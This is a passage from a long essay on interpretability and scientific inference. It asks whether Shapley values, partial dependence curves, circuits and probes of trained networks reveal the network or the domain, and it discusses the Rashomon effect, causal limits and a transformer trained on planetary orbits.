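The interventional result (1, 0) is true to the network, which uses only x₁, while the conditional result (0.6, 0.4) is true to the data, in which x₂ carries a good deal of information about the output. For any correlation ρ, the conditional scores in this example are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2. They equal the interventional scores when the inputs are independent and approach an even split as the inputs become identical.

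Each version has a drawback. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that the conditional version can credit an input that has no effect on the output. The interventional version runs the network on combinations of inputs that rarely occur, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes. In the example, about one in fifteen of the interventional version's artificial cases combines x₁ = 1 with a value of x₂ below −1.5, but fewer than one in ten thousand real cases with x₁ = 1 have an x₂ that low. This is harmless when f is simply x₁, but a real network's output for such a combination may depend mostly on its inductive bias.

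Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is better in general, and support this with experiments on both kinds of use. In one, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. For each borrower, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and set them to their averages one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. A rejected applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, and that decision depends on the bank's model.

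In the other experiment, the team took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia, and simulated a drug response by adding noise to the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes. They then fitted a lasso model, a linear model that tends to pick one input from a group of correlated ones and give the others a weight of zero. Ranking the genes by their conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by their interventional scores. If the model picks the wrong gene from a correlated group, the right gene has an interventional score of zero but still gets some credit from the conditional score.

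Chen and colleagues got a similar improvement by changing the model. When they used an elastic net, another linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated inputs, the interventional scores recovered more of the true genes. They report that fitting the elastic net took seconds on a laptop, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. So a choice made in training, as well as the choice of explanation method, can make an account truer to the data.

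The label "true to the data" may suggest more than the conditional scores establish. Both versions are calculated from the model f and the distribution of the inputs, without the measured outcome, so if f predicts badly, the conditional scores divide up the credit for a bad prediction. A high conditional score also doesn't show that an input is a cause. The leukaemia ranking was better because true genes moved up the list on balance, but the method credits harmless genes correlated with them for the same reason. Chen and colleagues could count the true genes only because they had chosen them. They recommend using the ranking to decide which genes to test further, which is about as much as it can support.

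### Reading the network as a whole

Freiesleben and colleagues draw the same distinction more generally. In a *model audit*, people study a network to learn about the network itself, for example whether it has errors or breaks a law, and its behavior on unrealistic inputs can matter. In *scientific inference*, people study a network to learn about the phenomenon, so they should ask only about properties that have a counterpart in the phenomenon. The audit should come first, because auditors start out sceptical, while scientists have to trust the network to some degree.

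The slope of the straight-line model of the grades stands for something about the pupils, but no single weight in the network does. Freiesleben and colleagues call a model elementwise representational if each of its parts stands for something. Some training methods are designed to work against this. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too much on any of them. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore consider it hopeless to look for information about the domain in single weights or units.

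Their positive proposal is that the network as a whole represents something, namely the *optimal predictor*. This is the function with the smallest possible expected loss, and statistical theory gives its form. Suppose three pupils have identical records apart from their mathematics grades, which are 8, 10 and 15. A network must give all three the same prediction. The prediction with the smallest total squared error is their mean, 11. If the loss is the absolute error instead, the best prediction is the median, 10. A network trained on squared error therefore approximates

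m(x) = E[Y | X = x]

the average outcome among all cases in the population with inputs x. This is a property of the domain, and it doesn't mention the network. If the optimal predictor would be enough to answer a question, then a network close to it can give an approximate answer.

Freiesleben and colleagues turn this into a five-step procedure and demonstrate it with the Portuguese pupils. In their example, a researcher wants to know how language skills relate to mathematical skills, and she has a network that predicts mathematics grades from all the recorded attributes.

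1. **State the question formally.** She asks what mathematics grade to expect for each grade in Portuguese. In symbols, the question is Q = E[Y | X_p], where Y is the mathematics grade and X_p the Portuguese grade.

2. **Check that the optimal predictor could answer it.** The optimal predictor m uses every attribute, while the question involves only one, so she has to average over the rest. By a standard rule of probability, E[Y | X_p] = E[m(X) | X_p]. Suppose a quarter of the pupils with a 12 in Portuguese have other attributes for which the expected mathematics grade is 8, and for the remainder it is 12. The answer for a Portuguese grade of 12 is then 11. Besides m, this step requires the distribution of the other attributes among pupils with a given Portuguese grade.

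3. **Apply the same calculation to the actual network.** Replacing m with the trained network m̂ gives

   g(m̂)(x_p) = E[m̂(X) | X_p = x_p]

This is the *conditional partial dependence plot*, a curve of the network's average prediction against one input. Freiesleben and colleagues call g a *property descriptor*. They require it to be continuous, so that a network close to the optimal predictor gives an answer close to the true one.

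4. **Estimate the curve from a finite number of cases.** For each Portuguese grade, she averages the network's predictions over the pupils who have that grade. Because some grades are rare, she adds six copies of the data with the Portuguese grade shifted by up to three points either way. She justifies this by the ordinary variation in pupils' performance and teachers' marking. The shift is an assumption about schools that she brings to the analysis, and it also smooths the curve.

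5. **Quantify the uncertainty.** The estimated curve differs from the true one for two separate reasons.

The *model error* is the distance between g(m) and g(m̂). It reflects how far the network is from the domain, and it arises because the network isn't the optimal predictor, so reducing it takes a better network. The *estimation error* is the distance between g(m̂) and the curve she drew, and it arises because she had a limited number of pupils to average over. It belongs to faithfulness because it concerns how well the curve describes the network. Running data from more pupils through the network reduces it, even if nobody knows their mathematics grades.

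In the example, the expected mathematics grade seems to depend strongly on the Portuguese grade only when the latter is between 8 and 17. Confidence intervals that cover both model error and estimation error are narrow in this range and wide outside it, where there are few pupils. Most of the uncertainty comes from the model error, so a team that reported only the estimation error would greatly overstate its certainty about pupils.

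One objection is that the researcher doesn't need a network, because she has the grades and could average the mathematics grades of all pupils with a 12 in Portuguese. Freiesleben and colleagues partly accept this, and advise against using a network when there is a more reliable way to get the answer. They think a network is useful when the inputs are easy to collect but the outcome is not, for instance because it lies in the future. The network can then fill gaps between the cases with known outcomes.

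The procedure also requires stating the question in terms of the inputs. This is easy for "Portuguese grade", which is itself an input. But the inputs to a network that reads X-ray images are pixels, and nobody knows how to write "size of the tumor" as a formula in pixels. Freiesleben and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### An assumption nobody can test

To draw intervals that cover the model error, Freiesleben and colleagues have to assume that the learning procedure is *unbiased*. This means that if one trained networks on many different samples from the same population, their average would be the optimal predictor. They describe this assumption as strong and untestable. The reason it matters is visible when they split the expected model error into two parts:

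expected model error = (g(m) − average of g(m̂))² + variance of g(m̂)

The average and the variance are taken over repeated training on new samples. A researcher can estimate the variance by training several networks on resampled data and comparing their curves. The squared term is the bias, and to calculate it she would need the optimal predictor, which is what she is trying to learn about. So she assumes the bias is zero and builds the interval from the variance alone. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) describes existing unbiasedness results for these curves that rest on the same assumption. The paper also separates uncertainty about one trained model from uncertainty about the learning procedure.

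The made-up network that outputs 5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9, is an extreme case. If a team retrains it twenty times on new data from the same range, all twenty networks may give nearly the same wrong answer, so the variance is tiny and the narrow interval misses the true value. Freiesleben and colleagues warn against trusting networks so far from their data. Bias can also occur inside the range, such as when the training procedure always smooths over a sharp step in the true curve. Agreement among retrained networks shows only that the procedure gives consistent results.

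A smaller problem is that researchers can rarely draw new samples from the population, so they reuse the data they have. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that this can lead to an underestimate of the variance.

### What a perfect predictor leaves open

Even if the bias and the variance are both zero and the network is the optimal predictor, the curve gives a true association but doesn't show what causes what. As Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge, their researcher can find out how grades in the two subjects are related, but not whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a pupil's mathematics.

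For example, suppose the outcome y equals x₁ plus random noise, so that the network f = x₁ is the optimal predictor. The conditional partial dependence plot for x₂ is the line 0.8x₂. This line describes a true association, since y averages 0.8 among cases with x₂ = 1. But the effect on y of raising x₂ by 1 depends on why x₁ and x₂ are correlated. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) cites the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that a dependence between two quantities has three elementary explanations: the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or they share a cause.

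| Why x₁ and x₂ go together | Average change in y from raising x₂ by 1 |
|---|---|
| x₁ influences x₂ | 0 |
| x₂ influences x₁ | 0.8 |
| something else influences both | 0 |

All three can produce the same joint distribution of x₁, x₂ and y, and therefore the same optimal predictor and the same Shapley values in either version. No amount of data of this kind, and no analysis of the network, can show which row is right. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) makes the general point that what a learning method infers from observational data is compatible with several causal structures, however elaborate the method.

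An experiment can show whether a correlation is causal. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* gives the example of a gene whose activity correlates with some trait. Biologists can knock the gene out, which sets its activity to zero, and see whether the trait changes. The correlation alone doesn't predict the result. Counterfactual claims about a single case are even harder to establish. No experiment alone can settle whether a particular pupil would have done better with tutoring, since nobody can observe the same pupil both with and without it. According to *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, such a claim needs an assumption about the mechanism.

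A researcher who knows enough about the domain can sometimes get a causal answer without an experiment. One way is to use a partial dependence plot, which averages the network's output over the whole population for each fixed value of an input, as the interventional Shapley value does. For x₂ in the example, this curve is flat at 0. That is the correct causal answer if x₁ influences x₂ or if they share a cause, but the wrong one if x₂ influences x₁. The *backdoor criterion* separates these cases. It requires that the other inputs block every non-causal route between x₂ and y, and that none of them is an effect of x₂. When the criterion holds and the network is the optimal predictor, the flat curve is the true causal effect.

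This complicates the labels "true to the model" and "true to the data". For a question about association, Freiesleben and colleagues want the conditional curve and object to averaging over unrealistic cases. For a question about cause, averaging over the whole population can be right if someone already knows how the inputs influence one another. They also describe the situation as favorable when the inputs have no causal connections among themselves and all act on the outcome, or when the training data include the results of interventions and the training method is designed to find a network that stays accurate under them.

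Even the association may hold only in the population the data came from. The grades came from pupils at two public schools in the Alentejo region of Portugal in 2005 and 2006.

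## The inference from an accurate network to a true account

Researchers who present an extracted account as knowledge of its domain usually offer two kinds of evidence. They show that the network predicts well, and they may also show that the account describes the network correctly. Getting from there to a claim about the domain takes one more premise. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The network reliably predicts outcomes in the domain (the *reliability premise*).
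2. The account correctly describes how the network works (the *faithfulness premise*).
3. A network that reliably predicts a domain's outcomes works the way the domain works (the *matching premise*).

Therefore, the account correctly describes how the domain works.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if all three premises are. Without the matching premise, the conclusion doesn't follow, because no other premise describes how the domain works. Claims about causes, mechanisms or laws need that premise, but a network close to the optimal predictor is enough to support a claim of mere association.

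People rarely state the matching premise, though Mengaldo does. In Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022), the neuroscientist Tatiana Engel says that researchers usually build a model that predicts a system's data very well, and then assume that "such a model should function in a way similar to the real system". Oh and Jin list examples from eight fields, including neuroscience, physics, economics and sociology, in which researchers explain a network to learn about the world. But they doubt that a scientist would publish a claim about a mechanism on this basis alone. They expect her to check the literature and run further experiments first, which suggests that she already senses the gap.

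### Why better scores do not close the gap

Oh and Jin argue that even high reliability and faithfulness scores cannot establish that an account matches the domain's internal structure. Researchers measure reliability by comparing the network's outputs with the domain's outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the account with the network. Neither calculation uses the domain's internal structure, so neither result can depend on it. A circuit-level account is more informative than a list of attribution scores, but the extra information is about the network.

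Oh and Jin support this with three cases. The first is a 2021 study by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but attribution maps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the images and on laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping the marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the maps correctly showed that the networks used the markers. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

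Testing elsewhere exposed that problem, but it would not expose a false clue that holds everywhere. Oh and Jin suggest the patient's position on the table as a possible example. Suppose sick patients lie differently from healthy ones in every hospital that anyone can test. A network that detects the position and a network that detects the disease would then make the same predictions on all the available images, and more images of the same kind would not help tell them apart. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would, but someone would have to produce that case deliberately, either by editing an image or by finding a ward that positions everyone the same way. Both require knowing something about the domain beforehand.

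In the last case, the network relies on no false clues and is right about every possible input. Even then, it may work differently from the domain. For example, a mechanical counter might advance one step at a time and return to 0 after 112. A network trained on its readings could learn to predict them all by adding cosines, as the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed does. A perfectly faithful account of that network would describe five frequencies that don't exist in the counter.

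A scientist's network might match the domain by luck, and her account would then be true. But with a mismatched network she would have had the same evidence (perfect prediction and a faithful account) and would have believed something false. Oh and Jin conclude that even when her account is true, she doesn't know that it is.

This seems right as an objection to treating the two scores as proof, but it doesn't show that they are worthless as evidence. A similar argument applies to any theory scientists infer from observations, since some other mechanism could always have produced the same observations, and scientists still have reasons to prefer some theories. Oh and Jin would reply that those reasons come from outside the network, which is their point. How much the outside reasons have to rule out depends on how many other mechanisms would have predicted equally well.

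### Equally accurate models that disagree

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Suppose someone wants to predict an outcome from the best five of 30 possible inputs. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and several choices may be almost equally accurate while giving different impressions of which inputs matter. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Machine-learning researchers call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

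Méloux and colleagues found many accounts of a single network. Many networks can also reliably predict the same data, which is called the Rashomon effect. This effect refutes the matching premise as a general claim, because if two reliable predictors work in incompatible ways, at least one of them doesn't work the way the domain works.

This is hard to observe in neural networks, because nobody can simply read off which hypothesis a network embodies. Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, avoided this problem by using a model that is flexible but readable. They wanted to explain the timing of *spikes*, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. In their model, a neuron's firing rate depends on a hidden quantity x, which moves like a ball on a hilly landscape under random pushes. The shape of the landscape, Φ(x), is the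 hypothesis. One valley means that the activity fluctuates around a single state, and two valleys mean that it switches between two. Since Φ can be any continuous curve, the model covers a wide range of hypotheses, and plotting the curve shows which one it has arrived at.

Genkin and Engel chose a landscape, generated artificial spikes from it, and fitted the model to those spikes by gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains neural networks. Each step gave a slightly different landscape, which they could compare with the one they had chosen.

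Early in the fitting, the landscape matched the true one closely. As the fitting continued, it developed features that the true one lacked, because the model had begun to fit chance patterns in that particular set of spikes. The score on held-out data, which is normally used to pick the best version, rose quickly and then stayed almost level through a long series of versions with different landscapes. Some overfitted models even generated spikes whose basic statistics were virtually indistinguishable from those of the true model.

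When Genkin and Engel repeated the procedure on new artificial data from the same landscape, the version with the best held-out score was sometimes close to the true landscape and sometimes full of false features. The held-out data contain noise too, so on a long plateau of similar scores, chance largely decides which version scores best. Common techniques against overfitting didn't solve the problem. More data reduced the risk of choosing a version with false features, but the risk was still substantial with realistic amounts.

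Genkin and Engel then tried choosing models on the basis that true features should appear in every sample of data, while false features that come from noise should differ from one sample to the next. The same feature can appear at step 50 when fitting one sample and at step 500 when fitting another, so comparing models step by step is misleading. They therefore measured each model's complexity, which rises as the landscape gains structure, and compared models of equal complexity fitted to different samples. The landscapes overlapped tightly up to a certain complexity and diverged beyond it. The models at this boundary closely matched the true landscape, and this held for several different true landscapes.

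The method was also applied to recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys, where neurons alternate between vigorous and faint firing. Earlier models had not settled whether this is fluctuation around one state or switching between two. Genkin and Engel split the recordings in half and fitted models to each half. The models that predicted best differed between the halves, but the models at the complexity boundary were consistent across both halves and across recording channels. The landscapes of these consistent models had two valleys, which suggests switching.

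The artificial data are strong evidence that a good held-out score can't replace a correct interpretation, since the true answer was known. The evidence for the new method is narrower. In the artificial tests, the model could always represent the true landscape, and for clarity Genkin and Engel took the noise level and the link between x and the firing rate as given. If such an assumption is wrong for real neurons, it is wrong in both halves of the recordings, and the error could pass as a true feature. Comparing samples removes only what varies between them, so it wouldn't have removed the patients' positions in Oh and Jin's example. Michalowski, in *How to figure out what you don't know*, an article from the laboratory where Genkin and Engel did the work, also cautions that the approach won't necessarily suit every situation.

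### Would success otherwise be a miracle?

The matching premise can be useful even if it doesn't hold for every network. Someone could defend the weaker claim that networks which predict very well probably work somewhat like their domains. The usual support is the no-miracles argument, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi used for the relation between an account and a network. Applied to a network and the world, the argument is that a network can hardly get thousands of unseen cases right by coincidence, so it must have picked up something real.

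A network that predicts accurately may have picked up only an association. The X-ray networks succeeded on held-out images because the markers went together with the diagnosis in those images too. Ptolemy's astronomy wrongly had the planets and the sun moving around the earth on combinations of circles, yet it predicted the planets' positions about as well as Copernicus's system did. A network's success is also less surprising because training adjusts the network until it predicts well, so its final accuracy is little evidence of how it makes its predictions.

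Probability theory shows what the argument needs. Let "match" mean that the network works like the domain in the relevant respect, and "success" that it passes a certain test. Then

odds of a match after success = odds before × P(success | match) / P(success | no match)

Suppose the odds that the network matches are 1 to 9 before the test, and a matching network would pass 90 per cent of the time. If mismatched networks would pass 60 per cent of the time, the fraction is 1.5 and the odds rise to 1 to 6, a probability of about 14 per cent. If they would pass only 5 per cent of the time, the fraction is 18 and the odds rise to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. These numbers are made up, but in general a high score is weak evidence if networks with the wrong mechanism get high scores too. Held-out data from the same source as the training data are a weak test for this reason. Tests under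 new conditions can be much stronger if the wrong mechanisms would fail them.

The starting odds also matter, and they depend on what people already know about the domain and the kind of network. So even this version of the argument uses outside premises.

### Convergence between networks

Agreement among many networks may provide a better defence. If networks with different architectures, starting values and training data all develop the same internal structure, that structure can't be a quirk of any one of them. The domain they share is a natural explanation for the agreement. The boldest form of this argument is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable.

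How far networks converge depends on the level of comparison. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which a circuit's overall algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, while the parts that carried it out changed. It also cites a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues of independently trained sparse autoencoders. Individual features could be unstable from one autoencoder to the next, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible, much as two maps can cover the same town with their axes drawn in different directions. A claim that one particular feature corresponds to something in nature therefore has weaker support than a claim about the whole set of features.

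The small networks that do modular addition show a similar pattern. They share the general method of adding with rotations, but the frequencies vary between networks. So convergence, where it occurs, supports a coarse description much better than a detailed one.

Even complete convergence would not show why the networks agree, because they usually share data and training methods as well as a domain. Any number of networks trained on the same X-rays could converge on the laterality markers. Networks can also agree on an error because they share an inductive bias, as retrained copies of the made-up ReLU network would beyond x = 1. Agreement is good evidence for a match only if the networks differ in the other things that could have made them agree. A convincing test for the X-rays would use networks trained on images from different hospitals, collected in ways that don't introduce the same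 false clues. If those networks still agreed, shared collection habits would be a less likely explanation.

### Evidence for the link

The philosopher Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, thinks people worry too much about what goes on inside networks. In her view, scientists can use a model to understand a phenomenon without knowing the model's inner workings. She thinks the obstacle to understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

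Her main illustration is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of coin lie on a checkerboard. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbors are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square, and this continues until no coin needs to move. The board ends up segregated even though the rule represents only a mild preference. The model shows that a city *could* become segregated through such preferences without institutional racism, which philosophers call a *how-possibly* explanation. A *how-actually* explanation would have to establish that some real city did. That takes evidence about where people want to live and why they move. Researchers gathered this evidence only years later, and it gave the model limited support.

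Nobody needs to know what programming language a version of Schelling's model uses, or whether it runs on a computer at all. Sullivan makes the same point about a climate model that has to compute factorials, such as 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A program can do this in several ways, and the choice makes no difference to an explanation of the climate. She thinks ignorance about the inside of a neural network can be harmless in the same way.

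In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan argues that machine-learning models succeed as highly idealised toy models despite their lack of similarity to their targets. She defends learning from opaque networks but gives up the matching premise, the general claim that successful networks resemble their domains. She asks instead for evidence of the link between each network and its target. Oh and Jin, who draw heavily on her work, ask for the same kind of evidence.

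The opacity may be less harmless than the comparison with factorials suggests. That comparison works because everyone involved knows what a factorial is and can check that a program computes it. We have no comparable definition of what a network that reads handwritten digits should compute. Even black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels allow 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs (about 10²³⁶), so nobody could list the right answers. Users know how the network did on a sample of images, but much less about what function it computes on the rest.

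Opacity matters even more for extracted accounts, because researchers need to know which link to test. In a later restatement of her view, Sullivan says that the higher-level features a model relies on matter, rather than its inner details, but researchers still have to find out what those features are. In the X-ray study, they could see where the link was weak because they knew that the networks relied on laterality markers. A faithful account therefore helps reduce link uncertainty, although it can't do so alone.

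Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with toy models and instead treats machine-learning models as *phenomenological* models, which describe regularities in the observations without necessarily identifying their cause. If this is the better comparison, using a network involves no claim about a mechanism until somebody extracts one and proposes it. That person would then have to provide the evidence, and it would be a mistake to fault the network for lacking a link that phenomenological models don't need.

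Some of the disagreement is about the word "understanding". Oh and Jin distinguish *explanatory* understanding from *objectual* understanding. On stricter definitions, explanatory understanding requires a how-actually explanation. Objectual understanding is a grasp of how things in a domain are connected, even if only probabilistically. They think a faithful account of a reliable network can contribute to objectual understanding once the account has some outside support. This is more guarded than Oh's position in 2024, when he defended these explanation methods as legitimate tools for producing scientific knowledge.

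### Building the structure in

If training for prediction doesn't identify the mechanism, an obvious response is to change the training. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) argue in *From Observation to Insight* that explanatory structure can't simply be extracted from a finished network and "must be encouraged during the learning process itself".

Posner and colleagues cite mixed results. Sparse autoencoders have found features in neural networks trained on protein data that correspond to known concepts such as binding sites. However, circuits in networks trained on single-cell data reflected which genes are active together rather than which genes regulate which, and networks that accurately predicted planetary orbits failed to learn Newton's mechanics. Posner and colleagues infer that interpretation fails mainly because the networks often contain no genuine mechanism to find, rather than because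 the tools are inadequate. They add that, mathematically, infinitely many internal representations can fit the same observations, so something besides the data has to select among them.

Their proposal is a *mechanistic world model*, a network that learns a small library of mechanisms and combines them in different ways to explain different systems. In simplified form, training would minimise

complexity of the variables and mechanisms + penalty for poor reuse + prediction error over all systems

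This rule would favor one mechanism that accounts for many systems over a separate mechanism for each. No existing method does all of this. Posner and colleagues compare ten partial attempts. Some discover variables, while others learn mechanisms or identify which parts of a system interact.

Posner and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish that structure must be encouraged. The failures show that training for prediction often doesn't produce the right mechanism, but it still could, and Posner and colleagues grant that larger predictive models may eventually acquire some of these abilities through scale alone. The mathematical point doesn't establish the conclusion either, because ordinary networks already have inductive biases that select among representations, and whether those biases select the right one in some domain is an empirical question.

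The weaker claim, that encouragement during training helps, has better support. Cranmer and colleagues, for instance, found known force laws more easily when training pushed the graph network's messages to be compact.

But pressure towards simple, reusable mechanisms leads to a true account only if the domain's mechanisms are simple and reusable in the way the training rewards. For the falling body in the first section, the shortest formula for the early data was wrong once drag became important. Oh and Jin make a general objection of this kind. A constraint on the network is a claim about the domain, so building it in supplies the missing premise before training instead of afterwards. The constraint also works only at the level of detail it specifies. A designer can fix a network's parts and their connections, but each part may still do its job in a way that has no counterpart in nature.

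Oh and Jin go a little too far, though, when they say that the structure in such an account comes from assumption rather than from the model. Cranmer and colleagues designed their architecture on the assumption that objects influence each other in pairs and that the influences add up, but the network had to learn from the data that the force falls off with the square of the distance. So an account can contain both the designers' assumptions and what the network learned from the data, and readers need to be able to tell them apart. Posner and colleagues also say that such systems need to be tested on cases where the true variables and mechanisms are already well understood, because accurate predictions wouldn't show that a system had recovered them.

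### Weaker conclusions that hold up

When designers build an assumption into a model, the safest conclusion is conditional. From Genkin and Engel's recordings, one can conclude that *if* the neurons' activity follows a landscape of the kind in their model, the landscape probably has two valleys. From a graph network trained on real planets, one could conclude that *if* the forces act between pairs and add up, they have a certain form. Such conclusions can be valuable, especially when there is already good evidence for the assumption. But the data must still be sufficient to identify one answer among those the assumption allows, and Genkin and Engel's plateau shows that prediction scores may not be enough to identify it.

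If a network accurately predicts an outcome from certain inputs, on data nobody used to build it, then those inputs carry information about the outcome in the population the data came from. This conclusion doesn't require any account of the network, and it can refute a theory that the inputs carry no such information. But it doesn't show where the information comes from. DeGrave and colleagues' networks showed that the X-rays carried information about the diagnosis, but some of it was in the letters at the side of the images.

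Even without special assumptions about the domain, an extracted account can be a hypothesis about how the domain works. Hu and colleagues describe a mechanism found in a network this way, and they add that researchers can't assume it corresponds to anything outside the network. For Oh and Jin, such an account is a serious candidate only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems whose structure is already known, or can be tested on the phenomenon. The last option is not very demanding, but it excludes an account that nobody could translate into quantities in the domain, such as an unlabeled feature.

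An attribution score suggests which input to look at but predicts little else. Hu and colleagues want researchers to work out what each part of a network does and how the parts depend on one another. This kind of account is easier to test than an attribution score. If it includes the claim that A affects C only through B, a biologist who can hold B fixed could check whether changing A still changes C. If C still changes, the account is false of the cell, even if it describes the network perfectly.

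## Planetary orbits predicted with and without Newton's law

Planetary motion is a good test case for extracted accounts because physicists already know the law. Researchers can train a network on orbits, extract an account of the force and compare it with Newton's.

It also has two famous accounts that predict equally well. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Anyone with enough past positions can fit the ellipse and follow it forward. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet, with mass m₁, and the sun, with mass m₂:

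F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Dividing the force by m₁ gives the planet's acceleration a, and the next position then follows from the last two:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a Δt²

where Δt is a short time step. For a single planet going around a much heavier sun, both methods give the same orbit.

### Near-perfect predictions

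Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets. They chose the masses and orbit shapes at random. They ignored the small pulls between planets and calculated the paths by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. The transformer received the coordinates at intervals of a week or six months, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 bins, and learned to predict the next entry.

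The model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems held back from training. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that predicts no movement.

These data can't favor Newton's account over Kepler's, because every path is an exact ellipse and a network that only fits ellipses can reach the lowest possible loss. In an online thread about the work, Vafa (2025) makes a similar point about the history: Newton's laws added little for someone who cares only about orbits, but they also explained pendulums, cannonballs and rockets.

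### The inductive bias probe

That is why Vafa and colleagues test the transformer on new tasks, where its inductive bias determines how it extrapolates from a few examples. They reason that a system with a Newtonian bias should extrapolate from the *state*, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Their inductive bias probe works like this for orbits:

1. Pick one point from each of 100 sequences and label it with a weighted sum of the six numbers in its state. The team draws 50 random sets of weights and keeps the one that best preserves the distances between states.
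2. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer on the 100 labels, which means training it further until it outputs labels instead of positions.
3. Repeat this with new points and weights to get 100 fine-tuned copies, and run them all on the same held-out inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, calculate how similarly the copies treat them:

   Î(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −average of [m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ)]²

Here m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D, and the average is over all 100 datasets. A value near zero means that the copies give the two inputs nearly the same output, whatever the task.
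5. Do the same for an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state, and plot the transformer's values against the oracle's.

If the transformer extrapolated from the state, the points would lie on a 45-degree line, but they were far from it. The copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

The same team's work on the board game Othello suggests a reason. They trained networks to predict legal moves and then fine-tuned them to output the board. The output boards contained errors but often allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. The training had apparently preserved the distinctions that affect the next move and little else. A network trained on orbits could likewise do without any part of the state that doesn't affect the next position.

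### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer to output the force itself. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the transformer's predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from a larger set of simulated systems and ran symbolic regression on its predictions, with m₁, m₂ and r as inputs. They did this for five samples, which they call galaxies.

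| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these equations resembles m₁m₂/r², and three don't contain the distance. For comparison, the team used an oracle that predicts each force from the two most similar states with known forces. Symbolic regression on its predictions returned Newton's law for all five samples.

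Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample, but their procedure makes this doubtful. All five samples are random draws of 1,000 points from one test set, and all the predictions come from one fine-tuned transformer. The transformer computes a single function, so five incompatible formulas can't all describe it accurately. A formula of at most 20 symbols that fitted one sample well would very likely fit another.

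The paper gives no score for how well the formulas fit, but the formula for sample 2 suggests that the fit was bad. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of our sun's mass, and for such small values of m₁ the formula stays at 0.5403. If the regression also measured mass in solar masses, it found a constant force, the same on every planet at every distance.

So the formulas probably reflect a failed search, since symbolic regression returns its best candidate even when no candidate is good. The oracle's success shows that the search can find Newton's law when predictions are accurate, but not that its result is meaningful when the predictions follow no short formula. The formulas are even weaker evidence about the original transformer, which outputs positions and had different weights before fine-tuning. This leaves the simpler finding that the fine-tuned transformer predicts forces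 badly.

Even that comparison favors the oracle, because it receives the planet's mass, m₁. The transformer receives only the orbit, which hardly depends on m₁, since the planet's acceleration is the force divided by m₁ and the mass cancels. Vafa and colleagues partly make up for this by including two labeled points from every test sequence in the fine-tuning data. Someone who knew Newton's law could scale those two forces by 1/r² to get the others. But the transformer would also have to memorize a separate constant for each of 1,000 test systems.

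Two of their other results are less open to this objection. In the experiment on our solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where each body visibly moves the other. Symbolic regression then gave m₁/eʳ, which at least grows with one of the masses and shrinks with distance, but is not Newton's law.

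### Reading the force without fine-tuning

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues object in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained weights, using a *linear probe*, which predicts the force from a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. They tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits from conditions outside the training data.

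| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged transformer | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 0.05 | 81.5% |

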